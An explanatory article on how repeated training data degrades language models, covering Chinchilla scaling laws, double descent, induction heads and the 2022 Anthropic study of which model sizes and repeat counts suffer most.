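# How repeated training data harms language models, and when mid-sized models suffer most

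## Background: training text, scaling laws, double descent and induction heads

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, called a corpus, and almost every corpus contains some passages many times. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) found that repeating a small part of the training text can damage the whole model, and that for a given number of repeats the damage is worst in a middle range of model sizes. Researchers still dispute whether mid-sized models suffer most in general or only under the conditions of that experiment.

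### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer that Hernandez and colleagues used splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in their case) a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable.

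The penalty for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The penalty is 0 nats for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Test loss is the average penalty per token on text that the developers kept out of training, and lower is better. Hernandez and colleagues give rough figures of 2.0 nats per token for a model of 800 million parameters and 2.2 for one of 400 million. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 13.5% and 11% for the correct token, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a twofold difference in model size. A model's loss is 0 nats on text it has memorized completely, so loss on the training text can overstate how well the model predicts new text, and held-out text is needed to measure that.

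Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about another four operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and this estimate was within about 10% of the full count for each. An 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs roughly 4.8 × 10^20 operations.

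### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens each and looked for a formula that would give the final loss from N and D alone. They settled on a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the additional loss from using a finite model, and it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a finite amount of text. The formula is commonly named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test the formula's predictions.

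The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published for this formula were substantially wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured dots of a published plot, refitted the formula and got a visibly better match; the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their version, in which B is about five times as large as the published 410.7, is

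L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens this gives 1.817 + 0.386 + 0.197, or 2.40 nats. Halving the model raises the middle term to 0.491 and the total by about 0.105. (The rough figures from Hernandez and colleagues imply a step nearer 0.2. They come from another corpus and another tokenizer, and absolute losses do not carry over between such setups.)

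A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Minimizing L while holding 6ND constant gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio D/N varies with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). The two exponents are nearly equal, so the ratio changes little. With the refitted constants, ten times the compute lowers it by about 6%. In practice the best ratio is near 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters. The constants first published would have given a ratio near 70.

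Twenty tokens per parameter is the right ratio only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run afterwards. The ratio also complicates comparisons between model sizes. If every model in an experiment gets 100 billion tokens, a model with 5 billion parameters receives 20 tokens per parameter and one with 100 million receives 1,000, so model size and relative length of training change together.

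The law also assumes that every training token is new. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, and the original work makes it too. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they needed and never went through it twice, so they could use training loss as a stand-in for test loss. When text is repeated, the hundredth copy of a page adds as much to D as the first, and loss on that page can fall towards zero while the model learns nothing that helps it predict other text.

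### Why training text repeats itself

Some repetition in training data is accidental. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four standard datasets for copied text. In C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the public web, they found one 61-word passage of marketing text about wedding designs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set. C4's creators had already removed exactly matching paragraphs, but that filter misses pages that differ by a place name or a date, and much of the web consists of such pages, generated from templates. By a looser test of similarity, 3.04% of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates, as were 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, where the same story often runs on several sites.

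Lee and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the copies. The models trained without them reproduced their training text a tenth as often, and their predictions were no worse. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models and found that those trained on the deduplicated data had still memorized some passages. Its explanation is that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to be imperfect, and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

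Other repetition is deliberate. High-quality text is scarce, and a developer who trusts an encyclopedia more than a random web page may want the model to go through the encyclopedia several times. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on an open-source model of that name, reports that a single pass over the data had become standard by 2022, but OpenAI had sampled the better parts of GPT-3's training data more heavily than the rest. The incentive to repeat text has since grown because, according to Lovelace and colleagues, developers filter web text more aggressively, give extra weight to curated subsets, and add a late phase of training on specialist material. Each of these practices leaves less text to fill a larger training budget.

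A model with a training budget of 100 billion tokens might train 100 times on a set of documents totaling 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the budget. These documents are the repeated pool, and 100 is the repeat count (many papers speak of "repeated epochs", an epoch being one pass through a set of data). The copies fill 100 million × 100 = 10 billion tokens of the budget, so the repeated fraction, meaning the share of all training tokens that comes from the pool with every copy counted, is 10%. The other 90 billion tokens appear once each.

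The repeated fraction equals the size of the pool times the repeat count, divided by the whole training budget. A pool of 1% of the budget shown 10 times fills 10% of training, and so does a pool of 0.01% shown 1,000 times. Raising the repeat count while holding the repeated fraction at 10% therefore shrinks the pool, which is easy to forget when reading a graph. The 2022 paper sometimes uses "repeated fraction" for the pool itself.

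The Chinchilla law can estimate how much the loss would rise if the extra copies neither helped nor harmed the model. The model in the worked case would then have 90.1 billion useful tokens instead of 100 billion. For 800 million parameters, the refitted formula predicts that this would raise the loss by about 0.008 nats, less than a tenth of the increase from halving the model. Hernandez and colleagues found damage comparable to halving the model in this same case, so wasted tokens cannot explain it.

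### Double descent

Double descent is a candidate explanation for why repeated data harms mid-sized models most. In textbook statistics, a model's error on new examples follows a U-shaped curve as the number of parameters grows. Error first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because it also starts to fit noise in its training examples. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues studied larger models and found that error falls again beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit every training example exactly. It often falls below the lowest point of the U. They named the whole curve double descent.

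One clear demonstration of double descent used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simple model, a weighted sum of random wave-like functions in which training sets only the weights. Test error peaked at 10,000 functions, one for each image, where the classifier was useless. As more functions were added, the error fell again, eventually below that of every model with fewer than 10,000 functions.

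The peak falls where it does because of how many settings of the weights fit the training data. A model with far fewer weights than examples cannot fit them all, so the quirks of individual examples largely average out. When the number of weights just matches the number of examples, exactly one setting fits everything, and its curve must pass through every quirk and error in the data, however sharply it has to bend in between. A still larger model has many settings that fit, and the usual training methods tend to find one with small weights, which gives a smoother curve. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting ten data points. With 40 functions, the weights had an overall magnitude of about 695, compared with only about 159 with 4,000 functions.

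In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same shape in modern networks, including transformers trained to translate. Today's language models are also transformers. The researchers found the shape again when they varied training time. To cover both model size and training time, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Test error should peak where this number is close to the number of training examples. Adding parameters or training for longer raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run.

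In image classifiers trained on data with 20% wrong labels, the effect of longer training depended on the size of the network. Small networks, which never came near fitting the data, kept improving throughout training. In large networks, test error fell, rose and fell again. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, fared worst. Their test error fell, then rose and did not recover, so stopping early would have been better. Which sizes count as medium depends on the amount of data and the length of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, because the larger dataset moved the peak in test error to models of their size.

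It is uncertain how much of this carries over to text. Wrong labels make the peak much sharper, and without them Nakkiran and colleagues often saw only a plateau. They offer the argument about solutions only as an intuition for deep networks, though it has a firm mathematical basis in linear models. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that linear models show the same curve and that researchers had described it decades earlier. Ordinary scaling studies of language models generally show no double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and the usual training algorithm may suppress it. Another possible reason, and a simpler one, is that a model that goes through its corpus once has no fixed set of examples to fit exactly. A repeated pool is such a set, a small dataset shown many times within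 a very large one. For some combinations of pool size, repeat count and model size, the model will be only just able to fit it.

### How an induction head works

Language models learn to use earlier text to predict the next token, so they predict better late in a document than near the beginning. This improvement, which involves no change to the parameters, is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens of a text.

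The best-understood mechanism behind it is the induction head, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described in very small transformers. Many of a transformer's layers contain attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer.

A text might mention "Mr Dursley" and, some lines later, reach "Mr Durs". The tokens are "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", then other material, then "Mr", "D", "urs", and the model has to predict the next token.

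1. In the earlier layer, a head copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The position that holds "ley" now also carries the label "preceded by urs".
2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with the labels at all earlier positions. The label on "ley" matches, so the head attends to that position.
3. The same head copies what it finds there and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

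Induction heads need two layers because of the labels. Without them, a head could match "urs" with the earlier "urs", but it would miss the position after that one, which is the one it needs. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

The mechanism cannot be read off so directly in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behavior. They feed the model a random string of tokens followed by the same string again. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and must make that following token more probable as the next prediction. The prefix matching score measures the strength of this attention. The evidence that induction heads matter is stronger for small models, where Olsson and colleagues showed a causal effect by disabling the heads, which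 sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models they rely mainly on timing, since the heads form early in training, at the same moment as in-context learning suddenly improves.

A model can also complete "Mr Durs" from memory, which is easy to confuse with copying if we look only at the output. If the repeated data includes the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model may memorize the passage. It can then produce "ley" at the first mention of the family, when there is nothing earlier in the text to copy. If the surname is replaced with an invented one, the memorized passage doesn't help, but an induction head still works from the second mention onwards because its rule holds for any pair of tokens. Memorization and copying both lower the loss on the repeated data, but only copying lowers it on text the model has never seen.

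## The 2022 training sweep: damage by model size and repeat count

Hernandez and colleagues trained a large family of models on mostly new text, with a small part repeated many times. They varied the model size, the repeated fraction and the size of the repeated pool. Training length was the same for every model, so the repeated fraction and the pool size together determined the repeat count.

### How the sweep worked

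Every model trained on 100 billion tokens. The text came from a 400-billion-token corpus made up of 55% heavily filtered web pages, 32% internet books, and smaller collections such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. The corpus was large enough for the researchers to train control models with no deliberate repeats. The repeated fraction ranged from 1% to 90%. Pool sizes covered about two and a half orders of magnitude, and model sizes ranged from around a million to around a billion parameters.

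The repeated pool was a random sample of the corpus, so the repeated text was on average no better or worse than the rest. This isolates the effect of repetition, because a model and its control differ only in how often some documents occur. However, the results may not apply when a developer repeats Wikipedia because it is unusually good. Hernandez and colleagues think it plausible that they would, but did not test this.

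The training settings came from an earlier Anthropic project, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their models have 13 million, 42 million, 197 million and 810 million parameters, and so on up to 52 billion, not counting the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Hernandez and colleagues reused the settings, which suggests that they counted parameters the same way. If so, the omission matters little for their 800-million-parameter model, whose table would add about 100 million, but it matters a great deal for small models. With the proportions that Askell and colleagues used, the 13-million-parameter model is 512 numbers wide. A table for 50,304 tokens at that width has 26 million parameters, twice as many as the rest of the model, so another team might well call it a 39-million-parameter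 model.

Hernandez and colleagues expressed the damage as a reduction in effective model size. The test loss of the control models falls smoothly as they get bigger, so each loss on the curve corresponds to a model size. If an 800-million-parameter model trained with repeats only reaches the loss of a 400-million-parameter control, its effective size is 400 million parameters, half its real size.

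This unit can mislead in comparisons between model sizes, because small models gain much more from each doubling in size. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, which is only a rough guide here, halving a model's size raises its loss by 0.48 nats at 10 million parameters and by 0.10 nats at 800 million. Two models that each perform like a model half their size can therefore have very different increases in loss. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) criticize the measure as hard to compare across model sizes and lengths of training, and they report wasted compute instead.

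Both measures are calculated from test loss. Hernandez and colleagues did not test the models on practical tasks such as answering questions, and they point out that a model can overfit its training data without getting worse at such tasks. Test loss also averages over everything a model has to predict, and they found that copying worsened more than the average.

### Damage by repeat count, repeated fraction and model size

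When repeated documents made up 10% of the training data, the 800-million-parameter model did worst if each of them appeared about 100 times. Its test loss then matched that of a control model with 340 or 400 million parameters (Hernandez and colleagues give both figures). Repeating a larger pool of documents fewer times, or a smaller pool more times, did less harm.

The damage grows steeply with the share of training data that is repeated. At the worst repeat count, a 50% share cut the effective size of the 800-million-parameter model tenfold. For a 90% share, Hernandez and colleagues report a 73-fold cut, which would make a model of that size perform like one with 11 million parameters.

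Part of this damage comes from a shortage of new text. A model with 90% repeats trains on only 10 billion tokens of new text, plus the pool. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that the shortage alone would raise the loss of an 800-million-parameter model by about 0.26 nats, whereas shrinking the model 73-fold would raise it by about 1.33. The missing text would then account for about a fifth of the damage at 90% repeats and, by the same calculation, about an eighth at 50%. These estimates are rough, but at both fractions, as at 10%, most of the harm seems to come from the copies themselves.

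The claim that mid-sized models suffer most comes from comparing different sizes at the same repeat count. With 10% repeated data and 122 copies, models below about 100 million parameters stayed close to their controls, while larger ones fell behind. Models near 1 billion parameters fell furthest behind. With 1,220 copies, the worst damage was at much smaller sizes. Models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like controls about 0.55 times their size, while a model of 1 billion performed like a control about 0.8 times its size.

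A model with 1 billion parameters is among the worst affected when it trains on 122 copies of the repeated data, but suffers fairly little damage at 1,220 copies. The reverse is true for a model with 10 million parameters. "Mid-sized" has no fixed meaning in these results, because the vulnerable sizes depend on the number of copies. Each model size also has its own worst repeat count, which is lower for larger models.

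### The band of harmful repeat counts

Hernandez and colleagues summarized this pattern with a fitted band. For each model size and repeated fraction, they looked on either side of the worst repeat count for the points where the damage had dropped to half its maximum on a logarithmic scale. If a model acts 0.5 times its size at worst, the half-way points are where it acts 0.71 times its size, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. They averaged these points over five repeated fractions from 3% to 90% and fitted a power law to each edge:

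lower edge: R = 4.2 × 10^6 × N^−0.56

upper edge: R = 5.1 × 10^7 × N^−0.50

R is the repeat count and N the number of parameters. For N = 800 million, N^0.56 is about 97,000, so the lower edge is at 4.2 million / 97,000, or 43 copies. N^0.50 is about 28,300, which puts the upper edge at 1,800 copies. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Lower edge (copies) | Upper edge (copies) |
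|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 505 | 16,100 |
| 100 million | 139 | 5,100 |
| 800 million | 43 | 1,800 |
| 175 billion (far outside the sweep) | 2 | 120 |

At 800 million parameters, the band's upper edge is about 40 times its lower edge, so a developer could easily land inside it by accident.

The equations also give the range of model sizes at risk for a given repeat count. The range is about 126 million to 175 billion parameters for 122 copies, and about 2 million to 1.7 billion for 1,220 copies. Repeating the data ten times as often thus lowers both ends of the range by a factor of 60 to 100.

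The fit agrees only loosely with the individual curves. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range for 1,220 copies is about 60 million parameters, which matches the measured dip. For 122 copies, the middle is nearly 5 billion, but the measured dip with 10% repeats was near 1 billion. Some mismatch is expected because the fit averages over different fractions of repeated data and most of the range for 122 copies lies above the largest models in the sweep.

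The curves for individual repeated fractions were also noisy, and only their average gave a clean trend. The researchers left out the runs with 1% repeats. Each curve had just six points, so the true peak could fall between two of them, and the researchers located the region's boundaries by drawing straight lines between points. They consider the general region fairly reliable but do not claim accurate boundaries, even for their own setup. They expect the boundaries to move under other conditions, especially with different regularization (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

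### Would two copies harm a model the size of GPT-3?

The last row of the table is for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. According to the fit, a model of that size could suffer half the maximum damage from text that it trains on only twice. Hernandez and colleagues therefore warned developers of the largest models to be careful about repeating high-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books.

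The extrapolation is weak because it extends the fitted line to a model more than 200 times the size of the 800-million-parameter one, where a small error in the slope changes the result substantially. If the exponent of the lower edge were −0.46 instead of −0.56, with the edge at 800 million parameters unchanged, the edge at 175 billion would be at 3.6 copies. With an exponent of −0.66, it would be at 1.2 copies, which is barely repetition. The equation also breaks down above about 670 billion parameters, where it puts the lower edge below one copy, so that training on a document once would count as harmful repetition.

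The fixed budget of 100 billion tokens further limits the extrapolation. A model of 175 billion parameters would get less than 0.6 tokens per parameter, compared with 125 for the 800-million-parameter model, and no developer would want to build such a large model with so little training. The two equations also predict only where the damage would occur, not how severe it would be at that size.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) reported a larger training run in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. This is reassuring for developers, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the fit, because four passes is below the lower edge of about 11 copies that the fit gives for a model of that size.

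Galactica, a language model for science with 120 billion parameters, comes closer to a test. Its developers trained it for 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens, and the harmful range for a model that size starts between two and three copies. Its validation loss still kept falling, and its performance on tasks kept improving. Catastrophic damage is therefore unlikely, but Muennighoff and colleagues note that there was no comparison model trained on new text alone, so new text might still have produced a better model. In both cases, the developers also repeated the entire dataset, whereas Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small pool within a much larger body of new text.

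### What happens during training

The results so far are from the end of training, but Hernandez and colleagues also tracked the test loss of 800-million-parameter models throughout. When 90% of the training data was repeated and the repeat count was harmful, the loss fell at first, rose in the middle of training and then fell again. This is double descent over training time, which Nakkiran and colleagues had found in image classifiers.

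With 50% repeats, the most affected models showed no such rise, and their test loss stayed on a long plateau. A developer watching such a run would see slow progress and might blame the learning rate or model size, since the curve gives no sign that the data is the cause. "Double descent" therefore refers to two patterns in this work. In the first, test loss rises and then falls within a single run, which is clear only when most of the training text is repeated. In the second, final test loss rises and then falls across finished models as the repeat count grows. The result for 10% repeats is of the second kind.

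Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar hump without any new text in the mix. They trained a separate model for each number of passes over the same 100 million tokens, so this too is a comparison between finished runs. Loss rose at 200 passes and was lower again in models trained for longer. The hump doesn't require a complicated network, since Hernandez and colleagues also found it in models that consisted of a single layer of attention heads.

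They also compared the test loss with the loss on the repeated pool itself. In runs where about 120 copies of the pool made up 10% of the training data, the test loss rose above the control curve at roughly the model size where the loss on the pool began to drop steeply towards zero. The damage therefore starts at about the size where models begin to memorize the pool.

This coincidence is good evidence that the two are connected, but weaker evidence that memorization causes the damage, because both change together as models get larger. Near-zero loss on the pool also cannot be harmful in itself, since models that completely memorize a very small pool are hardly worse than their controls. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the damage peaks where a pool is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity.

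The 2022 sweep did not include early stopping, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) or any other regularization. This gap is important because developers already use such methods against overfitting. Early stopping can help only where test loss rises, as it did with 90% repeats, because on a plateau no earlier model is better. Dropout and weight decay make memorization harder, so they could in principle reduce the damage at any repeated fraction.

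### Python code

To check whether the pattern was specific to English prose, Hernandez and colleagues ran a smaller sweep on Python code with 50% repeats. Performance again dropped over a range of repeat counts that depended on model size, but the fit was noisier and the two edges of the range were no longer parallel. According to the Python fit, a second pass would still clearly harm a model of about 200 billion parameters.

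The Python sweep is weaker evidence than the text sweep. Its fit combines only two repeated fractions instead of five. The researchers also had only 45 billion tokens of Python, so they went through them 2.2 times to fill the training budget. Even the supposedly unique data therefore appeared about twice, and some files probably appeared more often because programmers copy one another's code and duplicate whole projects. Because its baseline already repeats the data, the sweep is a poor basis for predicting what a second copy would do to a much larger model.

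Hernandez and colleagues also measured how well the models trained on text with repeats could predict Python. The models did slightly worse on this unfamiliar material than the general damage from repetition would explain, as might be expected given that they had overfitted part of their training data. With 50% repeats, the additional damage was equivalent to shrinking the model to 0.84 times its size, and with 90% repeats to 0.75 times. At lower repeated fractions there was little additional damage. The measurements were noisy and showed no effect of model size, so the researchers averaged over all sizes.

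### Fine-tuning after repeated data

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a different kind of text, repairs the damage. They fine-tuned models on Python after pretraining them on text at the most harmful repeat count. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models pretrained on only new text and trained others on Python from scratch.

The models pretrained on repeated data performed worst, even compared with models trained from scratch. The gap between those two groups was equivalent to a 1.6-fold reduction in model size. Hernandez and colleagues use the term "ossification" for pretraining that leaves a model worse off than no pretraining.

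The paper is inconsistent about which models had this 1.6-fold reduction. One passage attributes it to pretraining with 50% repeats, which had cut effective size tenfold. The discussion gives 90% repeats and a 73-fold cut, and the experiment's figure caption also gives 90%. The 90% version is more likely to be right, because the caption describes the runs directly and the discussion agrees with it.

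If so, fine-tuning removed most of the damage, shrinking it from a 73-fold reduction to a 1.6-fold one. The fine-tuning curves are consistent with this. The model pretrained on repeats lagged far behind the one pretrained on new text for several billion tokens of Python but eventually caught up, and it soon lost most of what it had memorized. The penalty therefore probably depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. A developer who fine-tunes on a few million tokens might see much more of the original damage than Hernandez and colleagues did.

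The researchers had hoped that repetition might explain why pretraining sometimes hurts, an effect called ossification that Hernandez had observed in earlier work. The results support this only in part, because only extreme repetition produced a large effect. The researchers still suspect that subtler repetition, such as repeated paragraphs or very similar documents, contributes to ossification in ordinary training, but they did not study it.

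### The fixed token budget

Hernandez and colleagues list the fixed budget of 100 billion tokens as the first limitation of their work. They trained their models before Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla results, and they followed the older practice of giving every model the same amount of text. A model with 10 million parameters therefore got 10,000 tokens per parameter, and one with 1 billion got 100. Chudnovsky and colleagues object that this left the larger models undertrained and the smaller ones grossly overtrained. Only the second part of the objection fits the results above, since even a model with 1 billion parameters got five times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

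The budget affects the comparison between model sizes because it determines how large the repeated pool is relative to each model. With 10% repeats and 1,220 copies, the pool in the 2022 sweep holds about 8.2 million tokens for every model. That is 0.8 tokens per parameter for a 10-million-parameter model but only 0.008 for a 1-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model has a hundred times as much to memorize for its size.

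If every model instead trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the pool grows in proportion to model size. At the same repeated fraction and repeat count, the pool holds about 16,000 tokens for the smaller model and 1.6 million for the larger one, or 0.0016 tokens per parameter for both. This removes the difference in tokens per parameter that might explain why one size suffers more than another. A dip at middle sizes in the 2022 sweep could therefore come partly from giving every model the same pool. This problem affects the finding about repeat counts less, because that finding compares models of the same size with the same amount of training. Chudnovsky and colleagues matched training length to model size and still found the greatest damage at an intermediate repeat count.

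## Measurements inside the models: copying and induction heads

Hernandez and colleagues tested how well their models copied a passage, how strongly the attention heads behaved like induction heads, and how small models predicted individual names. They concluded that repeated data harms copying and induction heads more than prediction in general. The evidence about copying is good, but the evidence that damaged induction heads explain the wider harm is much weaker.

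### Copying a repeated paragraph

The copying test used the 1,463-character opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a single input. A model has to predict the first copy from what it learned in training, but it can predict later copies by looking back at earlier ones. The loss on the whole input therefore depends mostly on how well the model copies. As with test loss, the researchers expressed the damage as a reduction in effective model size.

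When 3% of the training data was repeated at the worst repeat count, models of several sizes copied only as well as controls a third as large. Measured by test loss, the same repetition reduced effective model size by at most 1.15-fold. Copying suffered more than test loss at every repeated fraction, especially between 3% and 20%. The worst repeat counts were roughly the same for copying and test loss, and both fell as models grew.

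The contrast between 3 and 1.15 may overstate the difference. If small and large controls copy almost equally well, a slight worsening in copying corresponds to a large drop in size. This is plausible because Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning was about 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes.

Another result avoids this problem by using the loss directly. Hernandez and colleagues measured the loss of two-layer models trained with 50% repeats on each successive copy of the paragraph. In most models, the loss fell as the copies accumulated. At the worst repeat count, the loss was much higher, and the model predicted the last copy no better than the first. To check whether input length was the cause, they repeated the test with only the first 125 characters of the paragraph, and the model still gained approximately nothing from further copies.

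The model failed completely to copy, but it was badly damaged in every respect. It appears to be the 1.5-million-parameter model that the paper discusses elsewhere, whose test loss matched that of a 30,000-parameter model. A healthy 30,000-parameter model might not copy either. The runs with 3% repeats are therefore better evidence that copying suffers disproportionately, because the models in them were only slightly damaged overall.

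### Prefix matching

The prefix matching score does not depend on what the model finally predicts. For a random string of s tokens followed by its copy, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the formula for a commonly used version:

score = 1/(s − 1) × Σ A(s+i, i+1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1

A(s+i, i+1) is the share of the head's attention that goes from position s+i to position i+1. For a repeated string of four tokens, an ideal induction head attends from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4, and it scores 1. Random strings also rule out memorization, which the *Harry Potter* test can't do because books from the internet made up about a third of the training corpus and some models may have known the passage.

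Hernandez and colleagues give two different values for how much 3% repeated data damages prefix matching. A figure caption reports an average 1.47-fold reduction in effective model size, which matches the 32% reduction in the paper's summary, but the main text reports a twofold reduction. The 1.47-fold value is probably the correct average, since it appears in two places, and the twofold value may describe a single model size. Both are larger than the 1.15-fold reduction in effective model size measured by test loss.

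At high repeated fractions, copying still suffered more than test loss, but prefix matching on average did not. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their prefix matching result is therefore less conclusive than their copying result. The 1.5-million-parameter model was an exception. With 50% repeats, its prefix matching score was equivalent to that of a 2,000-parameter model, while its test loss was equivalent to that of a 30,000-parameter model. Both sizes are far below the smallest models in the sweep, so they indicate only that the damage was extreme.

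One possible reason for the mismatch is that the 2022 score measures only where a head attends, not whether it copies what it finds there. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and that seemed to help with translation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training examples that strengthen particular heads, also found that a probe based only on attention worked worse than one that included the head's output. Repetition might therefore have left some heads attending to the right place but copying less from it, which the 2022 score could not detect.

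### Predicting names in very small models

Hernandez and colleagues also compared individual predictions in models made only of one or two layers of attention heads, which are much easier to analyze than ordinary transformers.

A one-layer model cannot form an induction head, but it can copy more crudely with a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens with a gap. When the model reaches "Pot", a head can attend to "ters" anywhere earlier in the text and make "ters" more likely to come next. Because the head has no information about which token preceded the earlier "ters", this copying depends on the model having learned in training that "ters" plausibly follows "Pot". It therefore works for familiar combinations but not for an arbitrary invented name. Skip-trigrams also allow inexact copying, such as predicting "ters" when the earlier text contained "Potter".

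The largest differences in the *Harry Potter* paragraph were these:

| Model | Prediction | Control | Trained with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | "ters" after "Pot", last three occurrences | over 97% | under 4% |
| Two layers | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| Two layers | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

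The one-layer model trained with 10% repeats had a penalty of at least 3.2 nats for each of the last three occurrences of "ters", compared with at most 0.03 nats for the control. The control also did better on most of the other repeated names.

In the two-layer models, which can form induction heads, the results were less clear. The model trained with repeats was sometimes slightly better on repeated names, but it also made a few large errors. The worst was on "unDursleyish", which the tokenizer splits into "un", "D", "urs", "ley" and "ish". The word is new to the paragraph, so the model cannot copy it whole. But "urs" has occurred several times before, followed by either "ley" or "leys", and this partial match is enough to suggest the next token, which Hernandez and colleagues call fuzzy copying. The control model's odds on the correct token were about 500 times those of the model trained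 with repeats.

A broken induction head would produce this kind of error. But these are selected examples from a single paragraph, and they don't show how common such errors are. The clearest example comes from a one-layer model, which cannot have induction heads.

The researchers then looked for what had gone wrong inside the two-layer model. In a model made only of attention heads, each head adds directly to the scores of the possible next tokens, so they could calculate each head's contribution to a prediction. They used this to check whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it. They saw faint signs of both but no clear evidence for either.

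Head 0 appeared to be the induction head in both the control and the damaged model. This fits poorly with the suggestion in the paper's discussion that a skip-trigram head had entirely replaced the induction head in the two-layer model that could not copy. The two passages may concern different models, but the analysis of individual heads does not support the suggestion.

### Do damaged induction heads cause the wider damage?

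Hernandez and colleagues propose that memorizing the repeated data disrupts induction heads and that this harms the model as a whole. Their measurements show that the two kinds of damage occur together. They did not transplant healthy heads into a damaged model to see whether its test loss recovered, or disable the induction heads in a control model to see whether it then made the same errors. Either experiment could have shown that the damage to induction heads causes the wider harm.

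The proposal therefore depends on earlier evidence that induction heads matter for prediction. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, disabling one head at a time in more than 50,000 tests. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They also altered some one-layer models so that each head could look up a token partly by the token before it, which allows induction heads to form without a second layer. The altered models developed in-context learning, while ordinary one-layer models hardly do.

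In large models, the evidence is mostly about timing. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 over the same period. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that another change could have produced both. For example, a model might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They had no results from disabling heads in their full-scale models.

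Hernandez and colleagues in turn present their finding as further evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. This reasoning may be circular. If the plausibility of the 2022 mechanism depends on the importance of induction heads, it adds little independent support for that importance.

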